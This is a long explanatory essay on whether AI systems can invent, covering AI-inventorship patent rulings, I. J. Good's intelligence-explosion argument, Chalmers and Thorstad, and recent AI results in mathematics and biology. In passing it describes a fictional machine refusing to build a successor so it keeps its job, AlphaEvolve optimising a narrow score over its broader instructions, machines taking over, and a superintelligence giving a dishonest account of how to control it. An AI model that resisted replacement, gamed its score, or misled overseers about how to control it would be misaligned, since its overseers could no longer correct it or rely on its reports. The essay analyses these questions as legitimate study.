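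The US Patent and Trademark Office refused. It reasoned that an invention begins with "conception", the forming of a definite and permanent idea in the inventor's mind, and that machines have no minds. Thaler took the case to a federal appeals court and lost again in 2022. Mondaq's *AI As A Tool, Not A Legal Actor* explains that the judges relied on the wording of the Patent Act, which calls an inventor an "individual" and uses pronouns such as "himself" and "herself". They took "individual" to mean a human being. They didn't decide whether inventions that people make with the help of AI can be patented. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

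The British patent office also refused, and the UK Supreme Court upheld its decision in December 2023 because the Patents Act 1977 requires an inventor to be a person. The judges added that the result might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor himself and called DABUS a highly sophisticated tool. They also said they weren't deciding whether inventions made by a machine acting alone should be patentable.

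Most other countries have refused too. The Japan News' *AI Can't Be Listed as Inventor on Patent Applications* (2026) reports that Japan's Supreme Court ended Thaler's case there in March 2026. A lower court had said that the law was written without anticipating such rapid progress in AI, and that patents for AI-made inventions needed a wider discussion. Germany's patent court accepted a compromise that named Thaler as the inventor "who prompted" DABUS, a description he disputes. South Africa granted him a patent without examining whether the invention qualified for one.

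The USPTO has since changed its guidance on inventions that people make with AI. The earlier guidance, from February 2024, used an existing test for joint inventors, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025). Each person had to contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work, and that contribution had to matter when measured against the whole invention and go beyond explaining what was already well known.

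USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) withdrew the earlier guidance and applies the same standard to every invention, whether or not anyone used AI. According to Sterne Kessler's *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, the old test now applies only when several people share the work, and a human must have formed a definite and complete idea of the invention. Rich and Borella (2025) point out that the new guidance rests on the same court decisions as before. They think the new administration simply wants examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents.

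The new guidance treats AI as something like a laboratory instrument, according to Mondaq's *The Final Word?*. The comparison fits AlphaFold well, because a scientist who designs a new protein and checks its shape with AlphaFold has formed the idea herself, just as she would have with a microscope.

Comparing an AI to a microscope is harder to accept if a researcher asks the AI for a vaccine that survives heat and receives a complete, working design. Microscopes don't produce finished designs. The researcher had the goal, but it isn't clear that she formed a complete idea of the invention before the AI gave it to her. If she didn't, no human did, and she can't truthfully name anyone as the inventor.

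These decisions don't settle whether a machine can invent. The American and British cases depended on whom the law allows an applicant to name as inventor, so the judges didn't need to find out whether DABUS had really come up with the container. They would have had to reach the same decision about a machine that had cured cancer. The USPTO's argument about minds would also exclude every machine, however capable, unless people came to accept that some machines have minds. South Africa's patent doesn't show that a machine can invent, either.

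Patent law determines who gets certain rights, and legislators could have good reasons to reserve those rights for people even if machines did most of the inventing. A vaccine that survives heat would protect people no matter whose name was on the patent. Rules that reserve patent rights for people also make patent records a poor guide to what machines have invented, because anyone who wants a patent has a strong reason to describe the AI as a tool.

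## Would AGI be the last invention people need to make?

A machine that could do everything an inventor does could also design its own successor. That possibility led I. J. Good to his claim about the last invention people need to make. He developed the claim in a lecture, an essay and a paper between 1958 and 1965, and his expectations changed during that time.

### Good's three versions

Good was a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War. In December 1958 he lectured at an IBM laboratory about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. The printed lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), is mostly about nerve cells and how a machine might imitate them. Near the end, he imagines a machine good enough to design a better one, at a cost of perhaps $100 million. He thought an "explosion" would then clearly occur.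 People would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and no longer need to work. The result could be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so he considered it important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good also expected the change to be abrupt. He guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near some critical size, so there would be only a short time between having no very good machines and having many exceedingly good ones. He welcomed research on ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen that time and give people a chance to adapt.

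The second version appears in Good's 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, which describes a route to the explosion that starts with a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. If people could build that machine, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and for a little more they could match the baby Newton. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then advance faster than ever before, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat".

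He guessed the date would be 1978, exactly twenty years after the lecture in which he had guessed it would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half.

Good was more doubtful in the essay than in the lecture in one respect. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave people with machines that were "fantastically useful" for retrieving information but uninspired at everything else. He thought the odds were against a ceiling, but suggested in a note that there might be one because a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as a business or a country can be too large.

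The famous version came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good named and defined the machine, and predicted that people would no longer need to invent, instead of predicting the end of work. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his argument doesn't depend on the date because it concerns what would follow if such a machine existed.

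### The argument of 1965

Good put the argument into three sentences. With the steps separated, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
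5. The first ultraintelligent machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

The first step is a definition, so nobody can refute it, although nothing may fit it. The second step is true of design in the narrow sense, but people also have to build and test a machine, and bottlenecks in that work could slow every later step.

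The third step has a gap. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design better machines than people can, but Good also needs it to design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers filled this gap 45 years later in *The Singularity* (2010). He reasons that the machine can design something more intelligent than the most intelligent machine people can design. Since people designed the machine itself, its best design will be more intelligent than it is.

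This works only if "better at designing" means producing better designs. A machine that could draw in a minute what takes the best architect a year would far surpass the architect in speed, but its designs might be no better.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Even if each machine could design a better one, the improvements might not add up to an intelligence explosion.

Good's conclusion that people need not invent anything more doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. If a machine far surpasses everybody at every intellectual activity, it far surpasses them at inventing, so people could leave inventing to it even if it never designed a successor. The explosion matters more for AGI, which most definitions place at about human level, because a machine that only matches people would need some way to reach the level in Good's definition.

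### The proviso about control

Many people who quote Good leave out the fifth step. Chalmers ends the quotation just before it, with a full stop, and so does the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat objects to this habit. He points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good's wording implies that people won't know how to control the machine and will have to learn how from the machine.

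Leaving out the proviso that the first ultraintelligent machine is docile changes the conclusion. If the machine isn't docile, people need at least one more invention, a way to control it.

The proviso is also harder to satisfy than it sounds. A machine that honestly explains how to control it is already largely under control. If it isn't honest, people would have to find the flaw in an explanation from something far cleverer than they are. In 1958, Good had instead wanted people to give the machines the right aim from the start. In the 1962 essay, he ultimately wanted only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations. He imagined that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into one.

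### Three meanings of "last"

Good wrote of the last invention that people "need" ever make. People sometimes shorten his phrase to "the last invention", which could mean any of three things.

The first meaning is Good's own, that people no longer need to invent, though they might still do it. Computers have surpassed the world chess champions, so nobody needs a human to find the best move, but millions of people still play. Someone might likewise go on designing roof tiles. Good's meaning also depends on the machine's inventions reaching the people who need them. If the owners of the machine kept a vaccine to themselves, everyone else would still have a reason to invent one.

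In the second meaning, people stop inventing, which could happen even if they still needed to invent. Suppose companies gave all their design work to machines and stopped training engineers. If the machines then failed to solve a problem, there might be nobody left who knew how to work on it.

In the third case, no people are left to invent anything. Barrat clearly has this possibility in mind in *Our Final Invention*, whose subtitle refers to "the End of the Human Era".

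Good moved towards the third meaning. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but he was already unsure that the result would be good. He borrowed an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, though "the sign is uncertain". In 1998 he wrote a short biography of himself for an award ceremony. Barrat found a copy among papers kept by Good's assistant. In it, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction", because he thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

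### From human level to ultraintelligence

Good knew that a machine at human level wouldn't be enough. In August 1962 the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost.

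He gave no calculation for this claim. It seems to rest on the same idea as the examples of the lizard and the baby Newton, that a larger network of the right kind would be more intelligent. His own note about brains that are too large to organise is a reason to doubt it.

Speed is another way to close the gap. The institute's FAQ describes an emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a human brain, running at a million times normal speed. In one second it would do about 11.6 days of human thinking, not the 31 years given in the FAQ, which would take a speed-up of about a billion. A million-fold speed-up would still let one emulation do a million years of thinking in a year.

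Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his later response to commentators, he grants that the difference may not matter much in practice. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It would be about as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, even if a human genius could think each of its thoughts.

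The example depends on the people in it being geniuses. Someone who can't follow the mathematics of protein folding might not follow it even in a million years, and thinking faster would not make them any better at it.

Copying has a similar limitation. People could train one AGI as a vaccine chemist and then run a thousand copies of it, each working on a different design. This would be an enormous advantage over human chemists, who must each be trained separately. But the copies would probably all have the same blind spots. A thousand copies of an AGI as good as the best chemist alive could probably invent more than any existing laboratory, but if the original were only as good as the median chemist, the copies would get through a lot of ordinary work and might never have the idea that a single outstanding chemist would.

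Speed and copying could therefore turn an AGI that is already a good inventor into something close to Good's machine, at least for problems where most of the time is spent thinking. They would do much less for an AGI that isn't a good inventor, which would have to become more intelligent through recursive self-improvement.

### Chalmers's careful version

Chalmers distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Good's argument begins with a machine that has already far surpassed everyone, whereas Chalmers tries to show how people would get one:

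1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. There will therefore be AI++ before too long.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He adds "absent defeaters" to every line. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

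Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. He also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people should be able to produce it faster with foresight. However, some philosophers deny that any computer could reproduce what a brain does, and evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence.

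The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children isn't extendible, because parents can't produce a genius by doing the same thing better. Brain emulation isn't either, because a more accurate copy of an ordinary brain is still an ordinary brain. Machine learning probably is extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Today's leading models all come from machine learning, so if one of them became an AGI, the premise would probably hold.

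For the third premise, Chalmers makes Good's intelligence explosion precise. AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. If AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃ and so on, and each is more intelligent than its creator by at least δ, then the series must eventually reach any given level of intelligence.

If δ is a ratio and each system is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th generation is the first to be over 100 times as intelligent as the starting point, since 1.1^49 is about 107.

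The argument then depends on the assumption that the steps stay that large. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, according to which an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

### Better designers without an explosion

The proportionality thesis could fail even if every machine designed a better one. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% increase that leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain approaches 20% if the increases are added together, or about 21% if they compound.

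The table compares this with three other patterns. The first designer's ability is set to 1, and each gain is relative to the system that did the designing.

| Pattern of gains | First four gains | Ability after 10 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is half the last | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% | 1.21 | Never exceeds about 1.21 |
| The nth gain is 10% divided by n | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% | 1.33 | No limit, but doubling takes about 620 generations |
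| All are the same | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 2.59 | No limit |
| Each is a tenth larger than the last | 10%, 11%, 12.1%, 13.3% | 4.36 | No limit, and growth keeps speeding up |

In all four rows, every machine designs a better machine, which is all Good claims in his third step, but only the last two rows look like an explosion. The second row shows that shrinking gains don't always lead to a ceiling, although ability in that row takes 620 generations to double, so the machines would not leave people "far behind" quickly.

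The time per generation matters as well. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described what Chalmers calls a speed explosion. Suppose that computer designers take two years to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one because the designers now think twice as fast, the third takes six months, and all the doublings together take four years. Speed grows without limit in this example because the waiting times halve, whereas halving the gains would produce a ceiling. Chalmers acknowledges that physics would eventually stop a real speed explosion, but he doubts that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits.

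The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, will reach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, because they require each step in his series to be at least δ. He is right about the definitions, but someone who expects the gains to shrink will instead deny that every system can create a successor that is better by δ.

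Chalmers has a more substantial reason for expecting large gains. He argues that small differences in people's design ability seem to make large differences to what they design. For example, Turing's brain was not so different from an average one, but he designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing important.

The example supports less than he needs, because the proportionality thesis is about how intelligent the product is. Turing's computer was important, but it wasn't more intelligent than Turing, and nobody in 2010 could name a designer, human or otherwise, whose product was more generally intelligent than the designer.

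A teacher at a talk in Berkeley gave Chalmers a parody that illustrates the same problem. If people taught someone to surpass every existing teacher, this "superteacher" could teach even better teachers, since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone believes this, in part because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better. Pupils' brains also limit what any teacher can achieve. AI design might escape this second limit, because a designer can give its successor a bigger or better brain, but it is less clear that it escapes the first. Chalmers was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper examined the proportionality thesis, since he thought the prospects for an explosion might depend largely on it.

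### An explosion in the wrong ability

Even if some ability explodes, it might not be the ability to invent. Chalmers restates his argument in terms of two abilities instead of "intelligence". The first, such as programming, helps a system create successors that are better at the same thing. The second is one that people care about, such as doing science. An explosion in the first brings an explosion in the second only if the two are correlated.

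If an AI becomes steadily better at writing AI software, its successors might be superb programmers but still mediocre at inventing vaccines, particularly if AI ability stays as uneven across tasks as it is now. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. He answers that a superb designer of AI could probably also design a separate system that was good at inventing vaccines. That seems plausible where people can define a good result and supply enough data, but less so where nobody yet knows what a good result would look like.

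A related objection appears in square brackets at the end of Good's 1962 essay. Some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. Human scientists might also have an advantage in some fields, because they can get clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The objection is signed "A. Ed.", presumably by an assistant or associate editor of the book, *The Scientist Speculates*, which Barrat says Good edited himself.

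The objector's example was psychical research, the study of telepathy and similar phenomena, in which able scientists had worked for decades without a decisive result. It is a poor example, because the most likely reason for their failure is that there is nothing to find. The second half of the objection is stronger. Someone who has nursed a sick child through a night may notice something about how a medicine ought to work that nobody has written down. People could describe such experiences to a machine, but only the ones they thought to mention. If the objection is right, people would still need to contribute to some inventions even after an intelligence explosion, and Good's conclusion would be false in his own sense of "last".

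Machines that can design successors might also not do so. Good recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely obstacle, because people may decide to prevent an intelligence explosion or AI+ systems may decide that successors aren't in their interests. When he raised the first possibility with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government wouldn't try to stop such research, because a foreign power might then succeed first.

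### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that an intelligence explosion is conceivable but doesn't think anyone has given good reasons to expect one. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that the hypothesis that AI systems able to improve themselves will soon surpass ordinary human intelligence a hundredfold or more rests on "undersupported growth assumptions".

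According to an online *Summary* of the paper, he places the burden of proof on those who predict a long period of exponential or even faster growth. He regards this as an extraordinary claim that deserves very low credence until somebody supports it with extraordinary evidence. This is a fair demand to make of Good, who wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" occur. It has less force against Chalmers, who says he has no knockdown argument and asks people only to take the possibility seriously.

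Good ideas also become harder to find, because researchers pick the easy ones first. Spending on drug and agricultural research has brought rapidly diminishing returns, and the *Summary* reports that Thorstad expects the same of AI. This would put AI research in one of the first two rows of the table above.

He also draws on the history of computing. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his argument notes that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent. But a 2022 study by Thompson and colleagues found that exponential improvements in hardware had produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

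How damaging this is depends on the scale. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means expected odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 points means a hundred to one. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore makes linear progress in rating but exponential progress in odds. Chalmers had warned that switching to a logarithmic measure can make an explosion disappear, and he wanted a measure that fits the ordinary idea of intelligence. That idea is too imprecise to determine whether the rating or the odds is the right measure. The comparison also covers only hardware, while an AI that improved itself could work on its software too.

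The most important reply is that progress may not slow down if AI does the research. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, because the easy ideas have already been found. If a fixed number of people do the research, each doubling also takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows down as Thorstad expects. But if AI does the research, and doubling its ability doubles the amount it gets done in a year, each doubling takes only 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75, times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, an infinite number of doublings would take four years in total.

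Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so this difficulty alone doesn't rule out an explosion. But if each doubling took three times as much research as the last, the intervals between doublings would get longer even with AI doing all the work. The break-even point in this simple model is a factor of two, so the result depends on which side of it AI research is on. The reply therefore doesn't answer Thorstad's main complaint, because anyone who predicts an explosion still needs evidence for an assumption about growth.

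### Is the loop running?

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, so some evidence is beginning to appear. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so it is best treated as a rough indication.

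Good predicted something like this intermediate stage. He wrote that until somebody built an ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual feats would perhaps come from people and machines working very closely together.

Claude's share of the work can grow without causing an explosion. Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace, and arithmetic suggests why the two findings are compatible. Suppose 26% of the work used to take 26% of the time, Claude now does it instantly, and everything else takes as long as before. The whole job would then take 74% of the time it used to, making it about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly.

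The share could also rise to 100% without an explosion. If Claude did all the research and each new version still brought half the improvement of the one before, progress would stop near the ceiling in the first row of the table. Evidence for the explosion would have to show equal gains in ability taking less and less time. It would also have to separate the effect of AI's research from that of the staff and computing power that companies have been adding at the same time.

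## What have AI systems invented so far?

People don't have to wait for an intelligence explosion to find out whether AI systems can invent, because they can examine what the systems have already produced. Four questions help to judge each result:

1. Was it new? It has to be new to the world, not just to the system that found it.
2. Did it work? A proof has to be valid, and a medicine has to cure somebody.
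3. Who chose the problem? A machine deserves more of the credit if it chose the problem itself.
4. Who checked the result? A developer's own report is weaker evidence than a test by somebody with no stake in the outcome.

Even the people who announce a result can be wrong about whether it is new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that GPT-5 had only found solutions in papers that other people had already published. His site listed the problems as open because he hadn't known about those papers, so finding them was still useful.

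### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, has a better claim. It looks for new methods by writing and improving computer programs. Its loop, which *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) summarises, works roughly like this:

1. People supply a starting program and a scoring function, which is code that measures how good a program's results are.
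2. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and proposes changes to them.
3. AlphaEvolve runs the new programs and scores them.
4. It keeps the best ones and returns to step 2.

The language model's weights don't change during this process. The surviving programs store what the system learns about the problem.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply matrices. The standard method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes 8 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes 7 but needs more additions. A 4×4 matrix is also a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks and again inside them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), 49 remained the record for general number systems until AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for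 matrices of complex numbers, which engineers use to describe waves and electric currents.

The saving grows when the blocks are themselves made of blocks. For two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, five layers of the new method take about 255 million multiplications, about 10% fewer than the 282 million Strassen's method takes. A computer might not finish any sooner, because it also spends time on additions and on moving data.

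AlphaEvolve's method was new, but one that Abraham Waksman published in 1970 needs fewer multiplications, only 46. Waksman's method sometimes swaps the order of two factors. This doesn't matter for numbers, since 3 × 5 equals 5 × 3, but it gives wrong answers when the factors are blocks of a larger matrix, so the method can't be nested like Strassen's or AlphaEvolve's. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) soon improved on AlphaEvolve's result, presenting a version in June 2025 that doesn't need complex numbers.

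### Why AlphaEvolve needs a score

Matrix multiplication suits AlphaEvolve because a computer can check a proposed method exactly. The computer works through the algebra to confirm that the method gives the right answer for every pair of matrices, and it counts the multiplications. Many proposals are useless, and repeatedly generating and testing methods is practical only because a computer can discard the useless ones without anybody reading them.

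The score also has to show how close a failed program came to the goal. If every failure scored zero, AlphaEvolve would have no basis for building on a near miss rather than on nonsense.

AlphaEvolve optimises the score even when its instructions are broader. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a problem that depends on a whole number n. The instructions were to find a construction that worked for every n, but the scoring function tested only a sample of values, perfect squares such as 4, 9 and 16. AlphaEvolve found the best solution for all the perfect squares, sometimes without identifying the principle behind it. For other values of n, its constructions were best only some of the time.

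In the AlphaEvolve work, people chose the problem and defined success, while the system conceived, tested and revised the solutions. That makes it an inventor in the same sense as a chemist whose manager chose her problem, although the chemist can usually tell when her manager has asked for the wrong thing.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Erdős problems

Most open problems in mathematics call for the proof of a general statement, which a simple program cannot score. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore requires proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, and Bloom runs the Erdős website.

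Company announcements are not a fair test of AI systems because, as the mathematician Terence Tao complained, "Successes are announced and failures are not." Without the failures, nobody can work out how often a system succeeds. Companies also often don't disclose what a result cost or how much mathematicians helped.

Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. He chose the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting, and a human who solved any of them would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time and no human guidance.

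A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. It disproved one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with a larger budget, and it solved three more problems. One dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} qualifies, but {1, 2, 3} doesn't, because 1 + 2 = 3.

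Some such sets are more compact than those built by doubling. The largest number in {3, 5, 6, 7}, for example, is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. For {1, 2, 4, 8} the fraction is 8/16, or 0.5, and for {3, 5, 6, 7} it is 7/16, or about 0.44. The lowest fraction anyone had achieved for large sets was about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for every positive fraction, however small, there is a set that goes below it. The proof doesn't show how many numbers that set must have.

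This disproof first appeared during the benchmark run, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it there because it had cost $405. Including all the extra attempts, the five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing. Astra also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures without solving any. It disproved one conjecture six times, and on a first look Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among those disproofs.

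The results do well on the first two questions. Nobody had published a solution that Astra could have copied, and Lean confirmed the proofs. It is less clear how new the ideas are, since a small, overlooked change to a known method can solve a famous problem. Bloom was still working out what the proofs contained, and he found the disproof of Erdős's early conjecture more natural after restating it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points.

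These are also discoveries more than inventions. Whether Erdős's conjecture was true didn't depend on anyone proving it. A proof can contain an invention if its method lets mathematicians do something they couldn't do before, but they will have to use the method to find out whether it does.

Astra didn't choose the problems either. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that people admired Erdős as much for his questions as for his theorems. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering what to prove is often much harder than proving it.

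### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claimed solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems, which OpenAI described as all "of substantial interest to their respective mathematical communities". The proofs passed Lean's checks, but as SiliconANGLE pointed out, a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

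Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, according to Scientific American. OpenAI's first press release had said that none of the problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but it can't detect whether the proof is less original than announced.

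In September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of liquids and gases always have smooth solutions. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's fear that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now "trigger a massive amount of AI-powered effort to flatten it". If he is right, mathematicians still help choose the problems AI systems work on, sometimes without meaning to. They may stop telling one another what looks promising.

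Then, in October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from that model, many of them with Lean proofs. The best outside evidence about them comes from the Erdős benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the benchmark, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October and credited OpenAI's release with many of them. Bloom had selected the problems before the release, so OpenAI couldn't have filled the list with easy ones.

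The rise from 2 to 17 doesn't measure how much better the new model is, because the 17 include solutions from anyone and OpenAI wasn't limited to $300 a problem. The list also covers only a small part of the 722 manuscripts.

Anybody with a computer can recheck a Lean proof, but experts have to read the manuscripts without one, which is slow. OpenAI warned that these manuscripts could contain errors. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a recent trial in which thirty referees reviewed 39 proofs by AI systems. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would need about 555 referees. Writing Lean proofs for them could also take a huge amount of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an earlier OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines to formalise, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

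Some of the 722 results are new and correct, and the rest are at various stages of checking. We can't tell from the number alone how many contain an important idea.

### A disputed enzyme system

Biology has no proof checker like Lean. On 23 September 2026, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, Anthropic announced the discovery of a system it named ART in viruses that infect bacteria. ART has three parts: a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene of unknown function, and a long row of repeated DNA sequences.

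Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Over 21 hours, about 950 agents collected more than 200,000 of the enzymes, narrowed them to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on the best 20. One agent noticed DNA repeats beside an unusual enzyme.

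In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why they find this promising. Ordinary search software sorts DNA by features that people have listed in advance, so it misses unlisted oddities. A human expert can spot them but can't read billions of sequences. Here the agent read the DNA itself and recognised that something was strange. The agents had more choice than AlphaEvolve has, because they decided which enzymes deserved attention within a family that people had chosen.

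Nobody knows what ART does. In Anthropic's laboratory tests, which human scientists carried out, the repeats appeared as separate short RNA molecules when the virus infected bacteria. That suggests the virus uses them for something. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suspects ART could be a new way to edit genes, but Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN the results "don't demonstrate gene editing".

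Finding ART was a discovery, not an invention, even if ART turns out to be useful. CRISPR, now the basis of gene-editing medicines, also began as a discovery. Scientists noticed odd repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987, but the invention came only in 2012, when others turned the system behind the repeats into a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place.

There is also a dispute about whether ART was new. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that the enzyme itself was not. Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to notice the repeats and the partner protein. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had studied the system for four years and that his unpublished work describes "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific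 discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude.

According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't show that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic denies drawing on his work.

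If Mestre's description of his research is accurate, he found the pattern before Claude did, though Claude could still have found it independently. Yoon and colleagues argue that it did, citing transcripts of the agent's work and signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the agent noticed the repeats when it read them, but weaker evidence that nothing in the model's training had made it more likely to look there. Outsiders can't compare the two findings until Mestre publishes his.

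Other biologists give the agents partial credit. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin thinks such systems are "really good at grunt work" if specialists direct them, and he pointed out that senior molecular biologists make up four of the preprint's six authors.

A less famous case is closer to invention. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude designed proteins that stick to chosen targets, and did better than human experts on some targets. Many medicines work by sticking to a target. A new protein that does so is an invention, even if it is still far from being a medicine. In its own published account of the project, the protein-testing company Adaptyv Bio describes a general model planning the work, specialist models helping with the design, and an automated laboratory measuring the results.

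### Research questions without an answer key

In each of these cases, the agents had a fairly definite target. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on broad research questions instead. The questions came from two AI papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a major conference, but not yet published. The agents received each paper's central question, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

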